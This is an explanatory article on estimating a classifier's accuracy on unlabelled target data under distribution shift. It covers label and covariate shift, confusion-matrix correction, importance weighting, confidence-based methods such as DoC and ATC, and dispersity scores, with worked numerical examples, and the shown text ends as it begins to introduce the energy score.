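# Evaluating neural networks without labelled test data

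## What does it mean to evaluate a model without labels?

Evaluating a neural network without labels means judging how well it performs on new data for which nobody has supplied the correct answers. A label is the correct answer for an input, and it comes from a person, a measurement or a later outcome. The usual evaluation procedure depends on labels. For example, a classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs of skin lesions into "benign" and "malignant". Its developers train it on some labelled examples and hold back others as a test set, then run the finished network on the test set. If the network gives the right class for 930 of 1,000 held-out images, its labelled accuracy is 93 per cent.

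That figure indicates future performance only if the held-out images resemble those the network will process later. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) observe in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* that developers of clinical systems routinely assume this resemblance, but that data from actual use often differ from the held-out data and lack labels.

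### Where the ordinary test breaks down

Some labels are too difficult or risky to obtain. *Uveal Melanoma Ground Truth Labeling in Machine Learning* (Kao, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options for labelling the most common cancer that starts inside the adult eye. Outlining a tumour requires an ocular oncologist, and there are few of them. A tissue diagnosis requires a biopsy, which can cause bleeding or a detached retina. Doctors therefore hesitate to biopsy small lesions, so the cases with tissue labels lean towards advanced disease. The labels that do exist may also contain errors, which affect any accuracy measured against them. For example, a lesion is more likely to be recorded as a melanoma if doctor and patient decide to treat it, and as a harmless mole if they decide to watch it.

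Other labels arrive late. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks afterwards. The wait is months to years for insurance claims and can be years in clinical prediction. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval a "blind period". Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses an earlier survey's division into four settings, based on whether labels are immediate or delayed and whether every case eventually gets one. Partial labelling is especially harmful when the model's own decisions determine which cases get a label. A bank that investigates only the payments its model flags will learn about false alarms but very little about missed frauds, so accuracy on the investigated payments is not an estimate of accuracy on all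 payments.

Sometimes a test set has labels but doesn't represent the data on which the model will be used. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested two skin-lesion models that had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on their own data. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one; guessing gives 0.5. On 656 images from a Stanford collection, the models' AUCs were 0.56 and 0.67. The researchers could measure the drop because the Stanford images have labels. A clinic that ran either model on unlabelled images from its own new patients would have had only the original, higher AUCs.

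The models' own datasets here are source data, which resemble the training data and have labels. The Stanford images serve as target data, the new and normally unlabelled data on which someone wants to evaluate the model. Any difference between the two in how inputs and labels are distributed is a distribution shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where tastes differ.

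Shifts come in several kinds, and the kind matters a great deal for what unlabelled data can reveal:

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input does not. A network trained on photographs may have to classify paintings, and a painted dog is still a dog.
- In label shift the frequency of the classes changes while the inputs within each class look the same. A specialist clinic sees proportionally more melanomas than a family doctor does, though each melanoma looks like any other.
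- The relation between input and label can itself change. Solozobov's case is the fraudster who adapts until a fraudulent payment has the statistical profile of an ordinary one, a change that no method can detect from the inputs alone if their distribution stays put.
- New classes can turn up, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls semantic shift. A classifier of ten bird species that meets an eleventh has no right answer to give.

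### The problem as Deng and Zheng posed it

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, gave the task a name, Automatic model Evaluation or AutoEval, and a compact statement. Ordinary evaluation takes a classifier f and a dataset of M inputs with labels, and divides the number of matches between prediction and label by M. AutoEval takes the same classifier and a dataset D of inputs alone, and asks for a function A such that

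A(f, D) = a,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that comes close to the accuracy the missing labels would have given. The target data must contain the same classes as the training data, which rules out the eleventh bird.

Even without labels, it is sometimes possible to estimate a model's accuracy. Deng and Zheng give the example of a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Someone who sees that the unlabelled test images are obviously unlike the training images can already guess that accuracy will be low. Their method trains a regression model to make this kind of guess from feature statistics. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) also requires the evaluation function to work efficiently on a model that wasn't used to build it, without changing that model.

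"Without labels" in this literature nearly always means without *target* labels. The classifier learned from labelled data, and many methods also use a labelled source set to tune the estimate. The methods produce a proxy, a score computed without test labels and used in place of labelled accuracy.

Accuracy is not always the right thing to estimate. As Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, when one class dominates, a network can score close to 100 per cent by always answering with that class. If lesions fill one per cent of the pixels in a brain scan, a network that never marks a lesion is 99 per cent accurate but useless. Their tool therefore also estimates quantities such as sensitivity, the share of true lesions that the network finds.

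### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers produce a number that looks like an estimate of their own reliability. The last layer computes one raw number per class, called the logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction, is about 0.67.

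That arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.67 is the true chance of being right. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches that chance. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). In a perfectly calibrated network, predictions made with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time, for every p. Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network from the 1990s was close to perfectly calibrated on a set of small images in 100 classes, while a far more accurate 110-layer network was much too confident.

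Calibration depends on both the model and the dataset. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy at the hospital where it was trained may be badly overconfident at another hospital. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports larger calibration errors under distribution shift for all the models it examined.

### Estimating, ranking and flagging

Evaluating a model without labels can have any of three goals, and papers do not always distinguish them.

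Accuracy estimation produces one number for a whole dataset. The measure of success is the estimation error, the absolute difference in percentage points between the estimated accuracy and the accuracy measured with labels. A hospital that will install a model only if it is at least 85 per cent accurate needs this kind of estimate.

Ranking orders several models by their performance on the same target data. A hospital that has already decided to buy one of three systems needs only this order. The natural measure of success is the rank correlation between the predicted and true orders, which runs from 1 when they are identical to -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the model-centric setting, in contrast to the dataset-centric setting, where a single model is evaluated on many unlabelled datasets.

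Error detection picks out individual predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that a doctor can recheck those images. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines success by counting the correct predictions a method flags together with the wrong ones it misses.

A good list of errors yields a good accuracy estimate, since the estimate is the share of the data left unflagged. But a good accuracy estimate can come from a bad list of errors. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 images wrong and a method flags 20 images, all of them among the 80 correct ones. The estimate is 80 per cent, which is exactly right, even though every flag is a mistake. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that errors can be found either. A network that is right 80 per cent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction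 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to find the errors because it is the same for every prediction.

Ranking and estimation come apart just as easily. Here are three invented models and two invented proxies, both meant to be read as accuracies:

| Model | Labelled accuracy | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 95% | 77% |
| B | 74% | 92% | 78% |
| C | 61% | 88% | 64% |

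The first proxy ranks the models correctly, with a rank correlation of 1, but its accuracy estimates are off by 13, 18 and 27 points. The hospital with the 85 per cent rule would approve all three models, although none qualifies. The second proxy is never off by more than 5 points, but it ranks B ahead of A, and its rank correlation is only 0.5. Estimates are certain to preserve the order of two models only when each error is smaller than half the gap between them. For A and B that means under 4 points, and good models for the same task are often closer in accuracy than that.

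Proxies on real data fairly often behave like the first proxy. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) follows a model trained on 2019 Reddit data through 2023 without retraining it. The proxy is the average of one minus the model's confidence, which would equal the error rate if the model were calibrated. It rose from 24.1 per cent in 2019 to 26.8 per cent in 2023, while the true error rose from 15.3 to 34.5 per cent. The rank correlation over the five years is 0.90, but the proxy overstated the error by almost 9 percentage points at the start and understated it by almost 8 at the end. The correlation is also somewhat weak evidence, because with only five points and an error that rose every year, any steadily rising quantity would score as well.

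Kiyasseh and colleagues stress that the order of their label-free scores is what counts. The two skin-lesion models scored 0.86 and 0.62, in the same order as their AUCs of 0.67 and 0.56. With only two models, though, a random order would be right half the time.

### Explanations, and how to judge them

Some proposed methods examine why a network gave its answer, usually with an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives an example using a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for the class "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, while the map for "boxer", computed from the same network, highlights only the dog.

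Several methods produce such maps. Two of the three described below use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a value in the network or the image changed slightly.

- Grad-CAM takes the coarse grids of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part.
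- Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.
- Shapley values, an idea from game theory, add the parts of the image one at a time and credit each part with the change in the class score that it brings, averaged over all possible orders.

An attribution map can itself be wrong. Checking one without a correct map to compare it with is a different problem from evaluating a model without labels, although both are called "evaluation without ground truth". Evaluating a model means checking whether its answers are right, so the missing truth is a fact about the world, such as whether a lesion is malignant. An attribution map is meant to show what the network used, so the truth needed to check it is a fact about the network.

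People can draw a box around the cat, and Selvaraju and colleagues use annotations like this in one of their tests, which checks whether the brightest point of the map falls on the annotated object. But the box only records where the cat is. If a network recognises cats by the sofa they lie on, an accurate map would highlight the sofa and fail the test. Checking an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model actually used to reach its prediction, requires experiments on the network. For example, one can cover different patches of the image and map how far the class score falls for each. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps of the cat and dog photograph look very similar to maps made this way.

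The two questions can have opposite answers. A network may misdiagnose a lesion while its explanation map faithfully highlights what caused the error, a ruler at the edge of the photograph. It may also diagnose the lesion correctly while its map is almost meaningless. Inferring accuracy from explanations therefore requires both that the maps reflect the network and that the chosen property of the maps correlates with correct answers.

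### The signals on offer

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, finds that practitioners mostly compare predictions with labels and use substitutes when labels are missing. The substitutes fall into four families. Confidence methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Disagreement methods run other models on the same inputs and compute the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Internal methods examine the network's features, gradients and weights, including how far the features of the target data lie from those of the source data. Explanation methods compute some property of the attribution maps, such as how stable they remain over time or how much of their total score falls on a few parts of the input. Yu and colleagues' survey covers outputs, distances between datasets and agreement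 between models, but has no heading for explanations.

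## What has to be assumed before unlabelled data can say anything about accuracy?

None of the four families of signals can work under every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on target data without some assumption about how source and target differ. Their proof gives the evaluator more than anyone has in practice: exact knowledge of the source distribution, labels included, and of how often each input occurs in the target data. The only thing missing is the probability of each label given an input in the target data. For two classes the argument runs as follows:

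1. If only one set of label probabilities fits what the evaluator knows, the accuracy of any classifier follows by averaging over the target inputs.
2. Suppose instead that two sets, P and P′, both fit. They differ on some inputs that occur in the target data.
3. Build a classifier that answers "negative" wherever P makes a positive likelier than P′ does, and "positive" wherever P′ makes it likelier.
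4. On each of those inputs the classifier is more likely to be right under P′ than under P, so its accuracy is higher under P′. But the evaluator has the same information in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both, and at least one of the two is wrong.

Suppose half the target images are dark and half are bright. Under P, 90 per cent of the dark images and 50 per cent of the bright ones are positive. Under P′, these rates are swapped. The classifier from step 3 labels dark images negative and bright ones positive, so it is 30 per cent accurate under P and 70 per cent under P′.

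The classifier in this proof was chosen because its accuracy differs between P and P′. One that calls every image positive is 70 per cent accurate under both, so its accuracy is known even though the label probabilities aren't. The proof therefore rules out only a method that works for any classifier and any shift. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't get around this limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes for a related problem that more unlabelled inputs determine the input distribution but not which of the compatible label mechanisms is the true one.

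Every method in the later sections therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not. Garg and colleagues' own method assumes that a confidence threshold chosen on source data still works on the target data, and some methods that compare models assume that the models' errors are independent.

### One flag rate, two accuracies

Covariate shift and label shift are the two most common assumptions, and they can lead to different accuracy estimates for the same data. Suppose a classifier flags chest X-rays for pneumonia. Half the patients in the source data have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of their X-rays and 20 per cent of the others, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. It flags 34 per cent of the X-rays in the unlabelled target data.

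Under label shift, the classifier still flags 90 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives, and only the share of positives, q, has changed. The classifier flags 34 per cent of the unlabelled data, so 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, which gives q = 0.2. Its accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82 per cent.

Under covariate shift, the chance that a given input is positive stays the same. Suppose for simplicity that the input tells us no more about the true class than the predicted class does. In the source data, 55 per cent of X-rays were flagged and 45 per cent were both flagged and truly positive, so a flag was right 0.45/0.55 = 81.8 per cent of the time. An unflagged X-ray was truly negative 0.40/0.45 = 88.9 per cent of the time. These rates carry over to the target data, where 34 per cent of X-rays are flagged, so the accuracy there is 0.34 × 0.818 + 0.66 × 0.889,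 or about 86.5 per cent.

| Per 1,000 target X-rays | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 180 | 278 |
| Flagged, negative | 160 | 62 |
| Not flagged, positive | 20 | 73 |
| Not flagged, negative | 640 | 587 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86.5% |

The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the classifier has become better or worse since it left the source hospital. A larger sample would not show which conclusion is right, because it would only confirm the 34 per cent figure.

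Garg and colleagues construct a similar case from two bell curves, one per class, mixed in different proportions in source and target. The target inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift exactly, so a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other. They claim that this holds for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because one term in the last step of their derivation has the wrong sign. Both assumptions give the same accuracy when the source classes are balanced and the cut-off is halfway between the two curves. But this exception requires equal error rates in the two classes, which the X-ray classifier doesn't have.

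### Correcting through the confusion matrix

The 82 per cent comes from a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) analyse in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They imagine a pneumonia detector, trained in August, that flags about 0.1 per cent of X-rays for several months and then 5 per cent in January. Because the detector is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

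The method starts from the confusion matrix C, measured on labelled source data. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μ be the list of shares of target inputs that the classifier puts in each class, and let w be the list of unknown ratios between each class's target frequency and its source frequency. Label shift implies that

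μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ.

The accuracy is then the sum of the diagonal entries of C, each multiplied by its class's ratio. In the X-ray example, the rows of C are (0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.40), and μ is (0.34, 0.66). Solving Cw = μ gives w = (0.4, 1.6), so the accuracy is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 1.6 = 0.82.

The method converges to the right answer as the sample sizes grow if the label shift assumption holds, every class in the target data also occurs in the source data, and C is invertible. This is true even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated.

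A class missing from the source data can make the estimate badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the target patients include no pneumonia cases, but 20 per cent of them have a new lung disease that the classifier flags 90 per cent of the time. The flag rate is again 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34 per cent, so the method again gives an accuracy of 82 per cent. But the classifier has no correct label for the new disease, so its true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent.

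The matrix stops being invertible when the classifier can't tell two classes apart, but the estimate becomes very sensitive to small errors well before that point. If a classifier flags 52 per cent of positives and 48 per cent of negatives, an error of one percentage point in the measured flag rate moves the estimated share of positives by 25 points. For the X-ray classifier, the same error moves it by only 1.4 points. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of w grows with 1/σ², where σ measures how far C is from being non-invertible. They suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses, or building C from its probabilities instead of its final answers. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that finds the class ratios by maximum likelihood, treating the classifier's outputs as the true label probabilities, so calibration matters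 again.

### Weighting the source examples

The 86.5 per cent comes from importance weighting. Since covariate shift changes only the mix of inputs, an evaluator can reuse the labelled source examples and count each one more or less heavily, according to how common its input is in the target data:

target error = average over source examples of [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × (1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if it is right),

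where p_s(x) and p_t(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target data. In the example each flagged source X-ray gets a weight of 0.34/0.55 = 0.62 and each unflagged one a weight of 0.66/0.45 = 1.47. The same formula works under label shift if the ratio of class frequencies replaces the ratio of input frequencies.

The weight requires p_s(x) to be above zero wherever p_t(x) is. If the target hospital sends X-rays of children and the source data contain only adults, there are no source examples of children to count more heavily. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) uses the general form of this condition as his main assumption, which is that anything impossible in the source is also impossible in the target. He calls this assumption rather strong.

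Even inside the source range, the ratio is difficult to estimate for images because two photographs are almost never the same. Lipton and colleagues compared their method with one that matches input distributions directly, but could not run that one on more than about 8,000 examples. A common shortcut is to compute the weights from the classifier's confidence alone. Garg and colleagues tested this on Living-17, a dataset built from the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average estimation error was 11 points when the target images came from the same subgroups of each class as the training images, and 27 points when they came from new subgroups. A plausible reason is that the classifier can be as confident on an unfamiliar kind of image as on a familiar one, and both images then get the same weight.

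Source labels can also be selective, as when a bank investigates only the payments its model flags. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives conditions, including covariate shift, under which the expected loss on the target data can still be recovered from such labels. To do this, one estimates the expected loss for each kind of input from the labelled cases, then averages these estimates over the target inputs.

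### When inputs and labels shift together

Real shifts often mix the two kinds. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others. Neither assumption covers this change, but it involves only the label and one feature, the state.

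In what Chen and colleagues call a sparse joint shift, the label and a few features may change together in any way, while the distribution of all the other features, given the label and those few, stays fixed. Their method, SEES, searches for weights that depend only on the label and a small number of features, and that make the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. The target inputs determine these weights if no class's distribution over the unshifted features is a weighted sum of the other classes' distributions. They show that the target inputs no longer determine the weights once more than half of the features may shift.

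In a simulated case they predicted positive COVID-19 tests. The positive rate was 40 per cent for both young and old people in the source data, and 50 and 80 per cent in the target data. The true accuracy gap between source and target was 15.5 points. SEES estimated 16.7 points, confusion-matrix correction 26.3 and importance weighting 1.6. The simulation had exactly the kind of shift that SEES assumes, so real shifts are a better test. The typical errors (root mean square, in points) for a tree-based model on data split by state or by year were:

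| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Confusion-matrix correction | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report an error reduction of up to 66 per cent, which is the result on insurance data when SEES is compared with importance weighting. Compared with confusion-matrix correction on the same data, the reduction is 19 per cent, and the discrete version of SEES does slightly worse. The datasets are also tables with named columns such as age, and it is much less clear what "a few features" would mean for the pixels of an image.

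Tasche studies a different joint shift, in which each example's weight is a factor for its input multiplied by a factor for its label. This combines the two standard assumptions, since it amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, but the target inputs alone don't determine the shift. In the X-ray example, a flag rate of 34 per cent is compatible with any accuracy from just above 34 per cent to almost 87 per cent, depending on the two factors.

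Other recent results recover a unique answer by adding structure or data:

- *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) lets the label and a group variable shift together, but fixes the mathematical form of the weights. It also needs a feature that affects the label in a way the shifting features can't explain.
- *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) allows one combination of class and background to be missing from the source data. In return, some region of the inputs must contain only negatives from that background. This would deal with the new lung disease only if it were a known class in an unfamiliar setting.
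- *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses many labelled source datasets, and assumes that the target differs from them only in ways in which they already differ from each other.

Even when the answer is unique, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to find it. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) uses the term "weak identification" for cases where quite different shifts produce input distributions that are hard to tell apart at the available sample size. It also distinguishes uniqueness from whether the chosen family of shifts contains the true one.

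### Can unlabelled data test the assumption?

The label shift assumption can sometimes be refuted without labels. Under label shift, the X-ray classifier would flag 20 per cent of the target data if no cases were positive and 90 per cent if all were. If it flagged 10 per cent of a large target set, the correction would put the share of positives at minus 14 per cent, so the assumption would have to be false. Lipton and colleagues propose a finer check, which weights the source inputs by the estimated class ratios and tests whether they differ from the target inputs by more than sampling error. Such a difference is evidence against label shift.

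Passing the check is weaker evidence, because Garg and colleagues' two bell curves would pass it perfectly even if the true shift were a covariate shift.

Unlabelled data can't refute the assumption of covariate shift while the target inputs stay within the source range. Tasche shows that one can always keep the source's label probabilities for each input and reweight the inputs to match the target exactly. Unlabelled data can therefore reveal inputs outside the source range, but not a change in the label probabilities within it.

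A violation can't be detected from unlabelled data if it changes the labels but leaves the inputs as they were. If the X-ray classifier flags 55 per cent of the target data, the same share as in the source data, both methods estimate its accuracy at 85 per cent. Solozobov's fraudsters, whose payments come to look like ordinary ones, could likewise leave the estimates unchanged while the true accuracy fell to almost any level.

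So the choice of assumption has to come from outside the data. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) calls most of its own assumptions untestable without labelled target data. Knowing the direction of causation helps somewhat. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems where the input causes the label. Pneumonia causes coughing, so by this rule label shift is the appropriate assumption. In an epidemic a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, which can't happen under covariate shift. But Lipton and colleagues add that neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both input and label. For example, an influx of older patients whose ages nobody records could change both how the X-rays look and how many of them show pneumonia.

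## How well does a model's own confidence predict its accuracy?

The average of a network's confidences over the target data is the proxy for accuracy that takes the least computation, requiring one pass over the unlabelled inputs and no second model. If the network is calibrated on the target data, this average equals its accuracy. The two can also be equal without calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

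Calibration on the source data doesn't guarantee calibration on the target data, even under covariate shift. Suppose a network gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8. Half of the source photographs are sharp and half are blurred, and the network is right on 90 per cent of the sharp ones and 70 per cent of the blurred ones. Its source accuracy is 80 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated there. If all the target photographs are blurred, and the chance of each label given the photograph is unchanged, its average confidence is still 0.8 but its accuracy is only 70 per cent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) lists covariate shift among the requirements for confidence-based estimates, but this example shows that covariate shift is not sufficient, even when the network is calibrated on the source data.

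In practice, a network's average confidence is usually higher than its accuracy. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested twelve ImageNet-trained networks on new photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that each network would keep its accuracy on ImageNet gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using the network's average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points.

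### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues' remedy assumes that a network is overconfident by the same amount everywhere. Difference of confidences, or DoC, starts from the accuracy on labelled source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

This reduced the average error to 7.2 points. Accuracy may fall faster than confidence, so a second version fits a straight line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. The fit uses source images corrupted with effects such as blur or noise, which keep their original labels. This version had an error of 5.0 points.

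Overconfidence is far from constant on very hard data. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. The networks were 87 points less accurate on these photographs than on their source data. Estimates of their accuracy were off by 39 points with the fitted version of DoC and by 48 points with average confidence.

### Counting confidences above a threshold

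Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence, or ATC, uses confidence only to decide whether an input falls above or below a cut-off:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled source data.
2. Choose the threshold that leaves the same share of source examples below it.
3. Take the share of target examples above the threshold as the estimated target accuracy.

Here are ten invented source confidences and ten target confidences, in descending order:

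| Data | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Target | 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.51 | 0.78 |

Suppose the network gets eight of the ten source examples right. Its source error is 20 per cent, so ATC needs a threshold with two source examples below it, such as 0.75. Six of the ten target confidences are above 0.75, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 60 per cent. Average confidence would give 78 per cent, and DoC would give 80 − (86 − 78) = 72 per cent.

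ATC's threshold would be the same whichever two source predictions were wrong, even if they were the ones with confidences of 0.92 and 0.55. Ten examples are too few to fix the threshold. Any value between 0.70 and 0.80 fits the source data, and the accuracy estimate ranges from 50 to 70 per cent depending on the choice. With thousands of source examples, this gap almost disappears.

Garg and colleagues compared the three estimates after temperature scaling, a standard recalibration that divides all logits by one constant, chosen to make the confidences fit the source labels as well as possible. The average estimation errors, in points, were:

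| Source and target data | Average confidence | DoC, no fitted line | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new collections and renditions | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, other collections of digits | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Living-17, new subgroups of each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups of each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

The first two columns are almost the same because temperature scaling brings the average source confidence close to the source accuracy, which leaves nothing for DoC to correct. ATC is clearly better than both, but an error of 14 or 20 points is too large for most decisions. Fitting a line to DoC doesn't solve this problem either. On Living-17, a line fitted on the familiar subgroups cut DoC's error on the new ones from 24 to 13 points, while ATC had an error of 10 without any fitting.

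Garg and colleagues use a toy problem with two classes and two features to explain why a threshold chosen on source data should work on other data. One feature always separates the classes. The other is a shortcut that matches the label in most source examples but has no lasting connection with it, like a watermark on the photographs from one hospital. A classifier that relies on both features is right whenever they agree, and its errors and low confidences both come from examples where they conflict. If conflicts become more common in the target data, the number of errors and the number of confidences below the threshold grow in the same proportion, so ATC's estimate stays exact. But if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target data, the two numbers may no longer grow in proportion, and ATC can overestimate accuracy.

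A single threshold can also fail when some classes are much rarer than others, because networks' confidence about rare classes tends to be biased. Li and colleagues therefore fit separate parameters for each class, for example one threshold for predictions of "lesion" and another for "healthy".

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Average confidence depends on the scale of a network's logits, which has no effect on accuracy. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the confidences, but the largest logit for each input is still the largest, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.51, dividing by 10 lowers it to 0.37, and dividing by 0.5 raises it to 0.87. A suitable divisor can bring the average confidence of a three-class network to almost any value between one third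 and 1, whatever its accuracy.

The scale of the logits matters most when confidence is used for ranking. If two networks have different average confidences, one may simply have larger logits. Scale can even change how one network's confidence ranks two datasets. In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose half the gaps in dataset A are close to 0 and half are 10, while every gap in dataset B is 3. The average confidences are 0.75 for A and 0.95 for B. Dividing the logits by 10 changes these averages to 0.62 and 0.57, so A now looks like the easier dataset.

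DoC has the same weakness. As the divisor gets very large, confidences approach the same value, the difference between source and target confidence vanishes, and DoC predicts that accuracy won't change. Division doesn't affect ATC when there are only two classes, because it keeps the confidences in the same order, so the same examples stay above the threshold. With three or more classes, the order can change. Logits of 1, 0 and −9 give a higher confidence than logits of 1.5, 0 and 0, but doubling all the logits reverses the order.

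Temperature scaling deals with part of the problem by using source labels to choose the divisor. In Garg and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points and that of ATC from 3.9 to 2.2. But on artificially corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the error of another version of ATC, which uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the highest one, from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

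### Confident predictions of too few classes

A network can also be confident and wrong in a way that is visible only across the whole dataset. A classifier of 200 bird species might assign nearly every photograph in a blurred collection to one of three species, with about 95 per cent confidence each time. If the collection has equally many photographs of each species, those three account for only 1.5 per cent of them, so the classifier's accuracy can't be much higher than 1.5 per cent.

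*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) adds a second signal, dispersity, which measures how evenly a network's predictions are spread over the classes. On corrupted ImageNet images, dispersity alone had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the accuracy of four networks. A plausible cause is that shifted images form a few clusters in the network's feature space, and the network gives each cluster one label.

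To combine the two signals, they write the softmax probabilities as a matrix P, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. They then compute the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how far its rows extend in each of several independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score of at most 1:

score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n).

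When every prediction is fully confident, the singular values are just the square roots of the numbers of images in each predicted class. For four images and two classes, this gives:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear-norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident, two images in each class | 1 | 1 |
| Fully confident, three images in one class and one in the other | 1 | 0.97 |
| Fully confident, all images in one class | 1 | 0.71 |
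| Probability 0.5 for both classes, all images | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who wants a percentage accuracy from the score that combines confidence and dispersity has to fit a line on labelled datasets, usually corrupted source images. Deng, Suh and colleagues tested this fit for twelve networks, each on 95 corrupted test sets, and reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. On ImageNet the average R² was 0.98, against 0.92 for ATC. The gap was wider on photographs of 200 bird species, at 0.99 against 0.73. For one of the bird networks, R² was only 0.30 for average confidence and 0.35 for ATC. A 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues also favours scores that combine confidence and dispersity.

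Dispersity indicates accuracy only if the target classes are fairly balanced. If all four images in the table belong to one class, a network that assigns them all to that class with high confidence is 100 per cent accurate but scores 0.71. Deng, Suh and colleagues report reasonable estimates under moderate imbalance but treat severe imbalance as a limitation.

### The energy score

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, use a quantity that keeps this level, the energy of an input x:

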